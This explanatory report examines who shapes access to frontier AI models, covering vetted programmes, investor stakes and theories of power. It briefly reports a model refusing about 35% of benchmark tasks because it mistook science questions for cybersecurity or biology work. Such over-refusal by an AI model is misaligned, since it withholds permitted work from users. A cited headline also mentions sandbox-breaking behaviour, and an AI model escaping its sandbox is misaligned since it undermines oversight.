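# Measuring private influence over who gets access to frontier AI

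## Who decides who can use frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of them are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text and other data. They can answer questions, write software, operate other programs and work on a task for hours or days without help. Only a few companies train them, because training takes so much money and computing power. In late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). A company that trains a frontier system and then offers or withholds it is commonly called a "developer".

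Customers almost never receive a copy of the model. It runs in data centres belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and users send it requests over the internet, so the developer can refuse any request, account or country. Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and the developers can't take back the copies. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the leading American systems. Someone refused by every American developer can therefore expect to get a model about as good as today's best fairly soon, but the leading models will have improved by then.

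An access decision grants, refuses, limits or withdraws the use of an AI system for a particular user or class of users. Developers make most of these decisions, but firms that own shares in a developer, cloud companies that supply its computers, large customers and governments also have an interest in them and can sometimes affect them. Whether a small set of these outside parties shapes who gets access is a question of cause and effect, and measuring their influence first requires knowing what the decisions look like.

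### The forms access takes

The widest form is general release, in which anyone who accepts the terms and pays can use the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way on 9 June 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Even a general release can involve rationing. Anthropic was unsure whether its computers could meet demand, so it planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June and charge subscribers separately after that.

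Developers restrict access by country and ownership even when a model is generally released. A developer can refuse accounts from some places, and under an ownership rule it also refuses companies because of who controls them, wherever their offices are. Governments can impose their own limits. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend its newest models. Developers can also check the identity of the person behind an account, although this doesn't establish what that person wants the model for. According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, Anthropic asks for a government identity document and a live selfie before it unlocks certain features, and it can ban accounts that fail the check or connect from an unsupported location.

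In a vetted programme, the developer examines who is applying and what work they intend to do, and admits only some applicants.

Reduced service, where a user keeps the account but gets weaker answers on certain topics, is harder to see from outside. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request. When they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic put the average share of sessions affected at under 5%, but the share varied widely between users, for example between a biologist and a novelist with the same subscription. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside evaluators ran Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long tasks with checkable answers,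 the model refused about 35% of the tasks because it mistook science questions for cybersecurity or biology.

In the narrowest form of access, only the developer's staff can use a model. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview, the model discussed in the next case, for some weeks before the company announced it.

A developer can change any one of these settings without changing the others, so it makes sense to treat them as separate kinds of decision. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5, but with the safeguards lifted in some areas and a much shorter list of permitted users, so the question of who could use "the model" in June 2026 has no single answer. The forms also differ in what an outsider can observe. A rejected applicant knows about the rejection and can complain. Someone who gets a deliberately weaker answer knows only if the developer tells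 them, and nobody can object to being denied a model they have never heard of. A researcher who collects access decisions from public records will therefore find many product launches and very few internal refusals.

### Project Glasswing

The clearest case so far of a developer choosing its users by name began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview but did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, it gave a group of organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve participants: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement did not name them. Anthropic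 promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic's stated reason was security. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model could also exploit flaws. It combined several in the Linux kernel, the core software on most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Anthropic expected such abilities to soon reach people who would misuse them, and it wanted the maintainers of important software to find and fix the flaws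 first.

A second announcement, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 2 June. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and increased the representation of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were also given access. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start.

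These are reasons for having such a programme and a rough description of who belongs in it, but they fall well short of a selection procedure. Neither of Anthropic's announcements included a full list of members, the text of the security requirements, the number of organisations that asked and were turned down, or an account of who made the choice. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying is to be expected where access is valuable and the way to get it is unclear. Without the names of the organisations that were refused, outsiders cannot tell whether those that lobbied hardest did any better than those that waited.

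It is hard to tell from the launch list why Anthropic chose these companies, and the same problem arises whenever someone tries to measure influence. The companies maintain software that a great many others depend on, so a developer thinking only about defence would have picked most of them. But several are also Anthropic's business partners, and many of the same names would be on the list if the developer were doing favours. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, and Amazon and Google are also investors.

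### Weaker answers without notice

Fable 5 brought Mythos-level ability to the general public on 9 June, with the visible switch to Opus 4.8 for sensitive topics. It also had a hidden restriction. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, which describes Anthropic's safety testing, covered requests about building frontier AI, such as the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic had deliberately made the answers less effective without letting the user know. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

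Complaints began within hours. Open-model researchers such as Nathan Lambert objected to losing access to the best tools in an underhand way. People usually friendlier to the company complained too, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who thought the policy supported the claim that developers use safety as cover for monopoly. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted its plan to send flagged requests openly to Opus 4.8 and to give programs calling the model a reason for each refusal. Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be sturdier, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests.

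Public complaints changed one part of Anthropic's access decision within about a day, but they changed less than the apology might suggest. Users gained notice but still could not use Fable 5 to build frontier AI. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

The motive for the restriction is less clear. Anthropic said it was concerned about foreign adversaries and rival laboratories improving their own systems. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, drawing on reporting by The Information, discusses the episode alongside a series of disputes in which Anthropic launched products that competed with those of its customers, including the design company Figma. Some developers suspected that Anthropic wanted to keep the best technology for its own applications. Either motive could produce much the same restriction on helping rivals build AI. The 0.03%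 figure does not show which one applied, because even a few requests could come from Anthropic's most important competitors.

### Access in late 2026

Anthropic has since moved from picking partners towards taking applications. It took a step in that direction in August with *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, which concerned the Cyber Verification Program. Until then, the program had relaxed safeguards only on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. But that month Anthropic was still blocking professional biology and drug-development queries on Fable, and had only begun to enrol life scientists in an access programme it was setting up with the US government.

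By November, Anthropic had settled on two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that version is available to all paying subscribers and to developers, directly or through the large cloud providers, and sends flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life-science researchers to apply for it. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable and about a third of the price of Mythos Preview, so the main hurdle is now vetting rather than price. The general version has also become less restrictive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of about 55% fewer blocked requests than with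 Fable 5.1. It also reports that companies on Claude's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without joining the verification programme.

OpenAI and Google run programmes on similar lines.

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak | Google: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals for the lowest of three tiers; organisations for all three | Individuals for the Blue tier; organisations for Blue and Red | Organisations |
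| Main checks | Identity or business verification; proof of security work for the higher tiers | Review of identity, risk and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | Background check on security history and ethical record |
| What approval brings | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: specialised cyber models as well | Gemini models for cybersecurity work |
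| Limits on use | Own systems, unless Anthropic approves a service for clients | Internal work on systems the user may lawfully test | Internal security teams; no sharing or resale |

The rules are far more explicit than anything Anthropic published in April. For firms that test other companies' defences, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists documents that will support an application for the middle tier, such as a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm can offer at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and a sample of recent work. Anthropic aims to answer applicants to the lowest tier in two days, and an unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven.

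Anthropic still has discretion, but now at particular points in the process. Meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access in its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic and the US government together review every application to the top tier, which covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic sets no deadline for these reviews. Under an October update to Anthropic's announcement, existing Glasswing members move into that tier, whereas a newcomer does not qualify just by running critical infrastructure. Choices that Anthropic made in the spring without a published procedure therefore still affect who holds the widest permissions at the end of the year.

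OpenAI requires customers to have an additional approval, beyond membership of the Red tier, to use its strongest model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a system trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws, and Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first. OpenAI states that a purchase or contract alone cannot guarantee a place in Daybreak. It also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity field, a criterion that leaves much room for judgement and probably favours large, well-known organisations.

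Google initially restricted access to its most capable model, releasing it at the start of October to selected defenders in the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). In a company blog post quoted in BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that releasing abilities at this level safely has to happen in phases. Google planned to use early testers' reports to improve the safeguards, and it set no date for a wider release.

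Fairwind has more than 650 partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* directs applicants to the account team that handles their Google Cloud business, so they ordinarily apply through an existing commercial relationship. No public information shows whether that relationship also improves their chances.

### The case for restriction and the case against

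The security argument for restricting access is that a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Other developers will soon have equally capable models (in June Anthropic expected this within six to twelve months) and may release them without adequate safeguards. If the people who maintain important software get the model first, they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Fixing a flaw in a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs the update, including organisations that never had access to the model. This is a good reason to give large software makers access first.

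The argument for a head start depends on repairs, because finding flaws protects nobody until they are patched. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic itself said that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and patching them. Glasswing also had only about 200 members when Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Organisations that write their own software gain little from repairs to other people's.

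The argument against restriction is that exclusive access can concentrate power. A group with sole use of the best model can see weaknesses in other people's systems that the owners cannot, and can do research or build products that competitors cannot match. If the model is also good at AI research, the group can use it to build the next one, so the advantage may compound. Goldman reported that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made this case against the limits on Fable 5. Howard argued that Anthropic could use its top model to advance the frontier while hindering others who tried, and that the imbalance would grow. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had predicted in April that eventually only model makers would have the most powerful models. Casado has an interest in who gets access. The Decoder notes that he sits on the board of Cursor,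 a coding company that both buys from Anthropic and competes with it.

How much weight this deserves depends mainly on how long exclusivity lasts and how much a lead of that length matters. Three developers now have models of broadly similar strength and open-weight models follow some months later, so a lasting monopoly by any one company looks unlikely at present. But a few months could matter a great deal if models speed up their own improvement, or if the holder wants to use a particular flaw before its owner can fix it. The two arguments are also stronger for some restrictions than for others. Limiting who can generate working attacks has a direct protective purpose, while the developer protects its own position when it limits who can build competing AI, whatever other effects that has.

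Commercial interest can be compatible with both arguments. Axios observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous hacking abilities with defenders while earning money from them, as both companies consider selling shares to the public. Anthropic suggested in its April announcement that an independent body of private and public organisations might be the best home for work like Glasswing in the medium term. In late 2026 the developers still run the programmes themselves, and the US government helps review applications to Anthropic's top tier.

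## What would show that a small group shapes these decisions?

For much of the 1950s and 1960s, political scientists argued over whether a small group of businessmen and officials ran American cities, or even the whole country. They studied some of the same places and came to opposite conclusions, partly because they looked for power in different ways. Anyone who studies access to frontier AI faces a similar question and has to choose a definition of power before collecting data.

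Suppose a cloud company asks a developer to admit one of its customers to a restricted programme, and the developer agrees. The developer might have admitted the customer anyway, so whether the cloud company had any influence depends on what the developer would have done without the request.

### Influence as a difference in probability

The best-known definition built on this idea comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which says that A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not have done anyway. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and ordering all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, so nobody would call that power over them. A police officer who makes drivers turn off a road when most would have gone straight does have some power.

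Dahl turned this into a number by subtracting one probability from another:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Here x is the act in question, w is what A does to bring it about, and M is the amount of power. In the cloud company's case, A is the cloud company. B is the developer, because its behaviour might change, even though the decision affects the applicant.

Suppose the developer admits a customer with probability 0.7 if the cloud company asks and 0.4 if it doesn't, so M is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The cloud company gets its way 70% of the time when it asks, but most of that success would have come without asking. If the two probabilities were equal, M would be zero and the cloud company would have no influence, however often it got its way. M can also be negative, for example if a developer anxious to look independent turns companies down because an investor recommended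 them.

Dahl added two conditions to help rule out false leads. A's action must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between them. The public complaints in June 2026 about Claude Fable 5's hidden limits meet both. Anthropic gave up the secrecy about a day later, and it is hard to see why it would have done so that week without the complaints. The critics therefore probably had a lot of influence over whether users were told about the limits. Anthropic kept the restriction on helping people build frontier AI, so the critics had little or no influence over that.

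A measure of influence means little unless the researcher also says what the influence is over, which Dahl called its scope. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their apparent influence on Senate votes from 1946 to 1954, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. Only three were in the top group on both lists. Similarly, an investor might affect which companies join a security programme but not which countries the developer serves.

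The second probability is hard to find because a developer makes each decision only once. A researcher has to use similar cases to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and those cases may not be similar enough. If the cloud company recommends only strong applicants, who would have had a 0.6 chance of getting access without its help, its true influence is 0.1 rather than 0.3.

Records also rarely show when somebody stayed out of a decision. Dahl avoided this problem by comparing a senator's support with the same senator's opposition. Suppose a developer accepts 70% of the applicants an investor supports, 40% of those it takes no position on and 20% of those it opposes. If the applicants are otherwise alike, support raises the chance of admission by 30 percentage points and opposition lowers it by 20. The total effect of 50 points is also the difference between 70% and 20%, so the researcher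 doesn't need the 40% figure.

Measuring influence requires knowing what people wanted before the decision. Dahl and his colleagues had no systematic record of what senators did ahead of a vote, so they ranked senators' influence using the votes themselves. Dahl pointed out that a senator who always guessed how the majority would vote, and joined it, would top the ranking without having influenced anyone. He called this the problem of the chameleon. An investor that hears of a developer's plans and then announces its support would look powerful in the same way. To distinguish this from real influence, a researcher would need a dated record of the investor's position from before it knew the plans.

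### Winning, holding office and being thought powerful

M measures one actor's influence over one kind of decision. The claim that a small group is in control is broader, and Dahl proposed a test for it in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). The supposed elite must be a well-defined group. It must want something different from any other likely group on a fair sample of important decisions, and its preferences must regularly prevail in those cases.

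For AI, the group might be every company that owns more than a stated share of a leading developer or supplies most of its computers. The researcher would have to fix the list before looking at the results, because if they could add whoever won each dispute, the group would always appear to win. Dahl worried about theories that can be adjusted to fit any result in this way. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can always say that hidden leaders stand behind them, and then that others stand behind those.

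The 1958 test is stricter than most talk about elites, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing as M. A group of investors could win 70% of its disagreements with customers because the developer's own staff happened to agree with the investors. The group would pass the test if 70% counts as regular, but its influence in the 1957 sense might be close to zero. A good study would need both the test's fair sample of decisions and an estimate of what the developer would have done on its own.

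Dahl was arguing against two other ways of finding the powerful. The sociologist Floyd Hunter used one of them, which became known as the reputational method, to study Atlanta in *Community Power Structure* (1953). He asked people there who they thought mattered. In one question, he asked local leaders to choose, from a list of forty names, ten people to decide on a community project. Hunter concluded that a few top leaders made the key decisions and a larger group beneath them carried out those decisions. Dahl objected that the question lumped all decisions together. The leaders might have picked different people if Hunter had asked separately about taxes, schools and attracting new industry.

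The sociologist C. Wright Mills started from the positions people held. *The Power Elite* (1956) argued that the heads of large corporations, the federal government and the military formed a fairly close-knit group that made the main national decisions. Mills's evidence was that they ran enormous organisations, had similar backgrounds and moved in the same circles. Dahl and other "pluralists", who thought power in America was spread among many groups, replied that someone in a high position may be a figurehead. Menges (1968), in *Ruling Elite Theories and Research Methods*, similarly worried that much political analysis rested on impressions about the power of visible groups such as the military.

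Both methods have held up better than the pluralists expected. Domhoff, a long-standing participant in the dispute, defends them in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science* (2007). Dozens of researchers used Hunter's method in other places and usually found business leaders at the top. But two studies comparing American and foreign cities found business leaders less prominent abroad, so the method did not give the same answer everywhere. The political scientist Clarence Stone later restudied Atlanta by examining actual decisions, and his findings largely supported Hunter's.

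Domhoff also argues that studying decisions is less reliable than it looks, because outsiders can seldom reconstruct a decision without archives or later testimony from people who were there. Dahl's best-known study, *Who Governs?* (1961), found that different groups prevailed on different issues in New Haven. Domhoff re-examined the city using Dahl's interviews and documents that had not been available to Dahl, and found that Yale University had played a large part in getting federal money for redevelopment. A study of AI companies based on announcements and press reports would have the same weakness, and it would probably be worse, since private companies publish less than city governments.

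Researchers can sensibly choose which firms to investigate by asking well-informed people who shapes access and by listing who sits on which board, but these answers and lists are weak evidence of influence by themselves. People who work in AI policy read the same news stories as everyone else and may just be repeating them. Their answers would be stronger evidence if they described particular decisions they took part in and said who wanted what.

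### Matters that never come up for decision

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* (1962) objects that all of this leaves out power that prevents a decision from arising at all. They agreed with much of the pluralists' criticism of Hunter and Mills, and Stone's (2006) short retrospective observes that they offered a third approach rather than defending Hunter's method. They argued that power has a second face, which people use when they limit public discussion to issues that cannot hurt them. In one of their examples, a professor privately resolves to attack a university policy but says nothing in the faculty meeting, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal or of being the only one to object, so a researcher who counts votes in that meeting will find no conflict.

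They developed the idea in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, published the following year. In their sense, a non-decision happens when dominant values, procedures or institutions keep a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide, not merely when nobody gets round to deciding something. Political scientists also call this agenda control.

Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, went a step further in the second edition of *Power* (2005; first edition 1974). The professor at least has a grievance, but Lukes argued that the most effective power may prevent people from having one by shaping what they believe and want, so that they accept their situation as natural or even good for them. There would then be no open dispute or suppressed complaint.

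These ideas would lead a researcher to examine different evidence when an AI developer turns away an applicant. Dahl's measure fits the refusal well because it is a decision with a date and someone wanted a different result. A researcher would ask whether some outside firm, perhaps a competitor of the applicant already in the programme, had made the refusal more likely. Bachrach and Baratz would add organisations that wanted access but never applied because they thought they had no chance. For Lukes, there might also be people who would benefit from the model but had come to believe that such systems were none of their business.

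A model that the developer never offers is harder to classify. During the weeks when only Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, no outsider could apply for it. But somebody inside the company decided to hold the model back, and an investor who had argued for or against this could have had influence in Dahl's sense. The same event can therefore be an ordinary decision within the developer and a non-decision for everyone else, and researchers who work from public records will see only the non-decision.

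An entry rule can matter more than any single admission. Because Anthropic did not publish its security requirements for Project Glasswing, an organisation could pass or fail without any chance to argue that the requirements were wrong. If one of the original partners had helped to draft them in a way that suited large firms like itself, it would have affected every later application without lobbying on any of them. A study of individual admissions would not reveal that influence.

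Lukes's claim is the hardest of the three to apply to AI. Developers warn the public that their best models are dangerous, and the warnings make people more willing to accept limits on access. The warnings may be right, even though they look like a way of shaping preferences. The flaws that Mythos Preview found were real, and someone who supports restricted access after learning about them has a good reason to. To call this domination, a critic would have to show that people would want something else if they were better informed. The critic would then be deciding what other people's real interests are, which is the part of Lukes's theory that has drawn the most objections.

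### Can anyone observe a non-decision?

Pluralists replied that a researcher cannot study something that did not happen. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), Raymond Wolfinger pointed out that no one, including the scholars who introduced the idea, had done empirical research explicitly on non-decisions. He blamed the concept itself, arguing that it rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life and was a poor guide to fieldwork. In *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"*, a reply to a more sympathetic critic in the same issue of the journal, he added that researchers could usefully study policy one issue at a time.

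The objection has some force, because many things don't happen in any given city, and most of them have nothing to do with power. But Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, also from 1971, shows that comparing cities can solve part of the problem. Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, Gary and East Chicago, which both had very dirty air. East Chicago passed a law to control the pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. A single company, U.S. Steel, had built and dominated Gary, while East Chicago had several large employers.

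U.S. Steel did little openly to oppose an air pollution law in Gary. Crenson argued that it didn't need to, because people expected it to object and for years didn't raise the subject. From interviews with leaders in about fifty American cities, Crenson also found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, even after accounting for how polluted the air was. Reputation was weak evidence in the argument over Hunter, but it is good evidence here because people kept quiet due to their beliefs about the company's power.

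Crenson reasons much as Dahl does, comparing the chance that a town acts when one company dominates it with the chance when none does. The difference is that w is now the company's position in the town rather than something the company does. M can therefore measure influence that works through anticipation. If w meant making a request, a company that never has to ask would never show up in the data.

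The comparison doesn't show what the residents of Gary wanted. A town that depends on one employer has more to lose if that employer cuts jobs, so residents might have knowingly accepted the smoke. Lukes answers that people would rather not be poisoned, other things being equal. He assumes in particular that cleaner air need not mean unemployment, which was a large assumption for a steelworker in the 1950s. Crenson gives fairly good evidence that the company's position delayed the issue, but weaker evidence that the delay went against what residents would have chosen.

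John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) examines this second problem in the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A London-based company owned most of the valley's coal-rich land. Residents were poor and had many grievances, yet they hardly protested for long periods. Gaventa studied about a century of the valley's history, compared it with other places, and looked for times when the company or its local allies lost some of their power. Residents did begin to organise and make demands at those times. Earlier defeats and fear of losing a home or a job explained the quiet periods better than contentment or indifference did.

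Gaventa's approach makes a claim about hidden power testable. If the barriers had come down and nobody had complained, contentment would have been the better explanation for the earlier silence. But other things can also change when barriers come down. New organisers may arrive with new ideas, and the demands people make afterwards may not be ones they held all along.

The hidden limits on Fable 5 allow a small test of the same kind. Users complained as soon as they learned of the weaker answers, so their earlier silence was not consent. This is evidence that Anthropic had power over what its users could contest. The episode provides no evidence about whether an investor or cloud company has similar power over Anthropic.

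Crenson's method would suit that question better in principle. A researcher could compare developers that differ in who owns them or supplies their computers, and see which kinds of access each one never offers. But there are only three leading American developers, and they differ in many other ways. A difference in the access two of them offer would justify little more than a closer look at how each made its choice.

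### Ability, effort, success and benefit

Much of the confusion about private influence comes from treating evidence of other things as evidence of influence. The most visible and most misleading evidence is that a company benefited from a decision. Amazon and Google gained from early access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had good defensive reasons to include them whether or not they were investors. Companies that publish open-weight models gain users whenever an American developer turns customers away, even if they had no part in the refusal.

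Power-structure researchers use who benefits as an indicator of power, and Domhoff lists it alongside who holds key positions, who wins decisions and who has a reputation for power. They hope that combining four imperfect indicators will offset the errors in each, which is reasonable if the indicators go wrong for different reasons. With the Glasswing partners, all four might go wrong together, because a large software company is likely to hold important positions, have a reputation for power and get early access whether or not it influenced the developer.

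Lobbying effort is also poor evidence of influence by itself. The organisations that lobbied Anthropic for Mythos Preview wanted it and thought lobbying might help, but they could have been wrong. Some of the most influential actors may not lobby at all, like U.S. Steel in Gary.

Success is closer to influence, but an actor can get what it wanted by luck. The sociologist Dennis Wrong defined power as the capacity to produce "intended and foreseen" effects on others, and Domhoff notes that Wrong added those words to exclude accidental success. Dahl's measure excludes most luck by subtracting what would have happened anyway, and it doesn't depend on intention. Suppose an investor mentions in passing that it is nervous about lawsuits, and the developer responds by closing a programme for academic researchers, which the investor had never heard of. The investor had influence over the closure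 by Dahl's measure but did not exercise power by Wrong's definition. Dahl's measure is more useful for finding out why researchers lost access, and Wrong's definition is more useful for deciding whether to blame the investor.

Ability is different because an actor can have it and never use it. Dahl called the resources behind it the base of power, and regarded them as inert until someone exploits them. An investor's right to block a sale of the company is one such base. It could give the investor a say in who gets access, if the developer's managers worry about annoying someone whose consent they may need later, or it could make no difference to access. The contract would show that the right exists. To find out whether it affects access, a researcher would need to know of at least one occasion when the managers wanted to make an access decision that the investor disliked, and what they did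 next.

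## How much control do investors and cloud suppliers have over AI developers?

Contracts and share registers show what an investor can do to a developer, and they are easier to study than private conversations. A researcher can measure this power by picking one access decision, such as closing a programme to academic researchers, and asking who could make it, who could block it and who could penalise the developer for it. Votes and board seats mostly determine who can make or block the decision. The severity of a penalty depends on what the developer would lose if an investor or supplier withdrew. The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in 1962 that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which grows with the value of what A provides and shrinks if B can get it elsewhere.

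### The main stakes

OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised large sums from companies that sell them computing power. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, noted that these stakes are huge but not controlling, and suspected that the investors avoided taking control only because it would have raised concerns.

Ownership percentages change whenever a developer issues shares, so each one needs a date. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% in October 2025 to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Anthropic's most recent figures come from the documents it filed before listing its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

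| Holder | Stake | Votes and board | Computing and resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% (October 2025) | Appoints and can replace all directors | – |
| Microsoft | About 24% (September 2026) | Cannot appoint directors | OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of cloud services; Microsoft resells its models |
| SoftBank | About 13% (October 2026) | Cannot appoint directors | – |
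| Amazon | $15 billion, with $35 billion more subject to conditions (February 2026) | Cannot appoint directors | $38 billion cloud contract, extended by $100 billion; resells OpenAI's models |
| Nvidia | $30 billion (February 2026) | Cannot appoint directors | Supplies chips |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Amazon | 14.7% (November 2026) | No votes, board seat or observer | Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036; Amazon resells Claude |
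| Google | 13.7% (November 2026) | No votes | Supplies computing; resells Claude |
| Seven co-founders | About 10% (November 2026) | 50.1% of votes on most matters | – |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors | – |

Published figures for Amazon's investment in Anthropic differ partly because they date from different years. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) lists $4 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, which raised the total from $8 billion to $13 billion. Infobae describes a further $20 billion as a commitment, whereas NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, also citing Anthropic's filing, calls it an option. An option would give Amazon something to bargain with, because it could choose whether to pay. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in instalments as Anthropic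 reaches targets for computing capacity.

Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic despite a 12% cap on its ownership. Much of Amazon's money went into convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* describes the cap as a limit on those exchanges, so the cap may not apply to every share in the same way. The 14.7% is also based only on shares already issued. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are about 11% of the total once staff options and similar rights are included. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own 23.8%.

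An investor can have a strong financial interest in an AI developer but weak formal rights over it. Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) reports that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and taken out a $10 billion loan tied to the value of OpenAI's preferred shares. If that value falls far enough, SoftBank may have to put up more collateral or repay the loan early. SoftBank therefore has a motive to oppose restrictions that would hurt OpenAI's sales, but the loan gives it no means of stopping them.

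### Shares and voting power

Even when shares carry votes, the size of an investor's stake can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three investors hold 49%, 49% and 2% of a company that decides by simple majority. No investor has a majority alone, but any two do, so the investor with 2% has as much voting power as each of the others.

The Banzhaf index expresses this as a number. For each voter, it counts the winning groups that would lose if that voter left, then divides that count by the total for all voters. Each of the three investors is essential to two of the winning pairs, and nobody is essential when all three agree, so each scores 2/6, or one third. The lawyer John Banzhaf made this calculation famous in 1965 by criticizing the county board of Nassau County, New York. Its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and needed 58 to win. Any two of the three members with the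 most votes could win, and no group without two of them could, so the member with 21 votes had no power.

Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot change the outcome of a vote on general matters that needs only a simple majority. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on these matters. The public's Class A shares have one vote each and together make up the other 49.9%. The founders' company therefore scores 1 on the Banzhaf index of voting power for these decisions, and everyone else scores 0. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which ordinarily have no votes.

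The index treats every possible alliance as equally likely, which is doubtful because real shareholders have friendships and quarrels. It is also of limited use for studying access, because shareholders rarely vote on which customers may use a model. Managers decide that, so it is more useful to know who can appoint and dismiss the people who supervise them.

### The foundation and the trust

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and now runs its business through a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. After a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company's shares, slightly less than Microsoft. But OpenAI's *Our structure* states that only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and that it can replace them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a new model, which gives it direct power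 over access.

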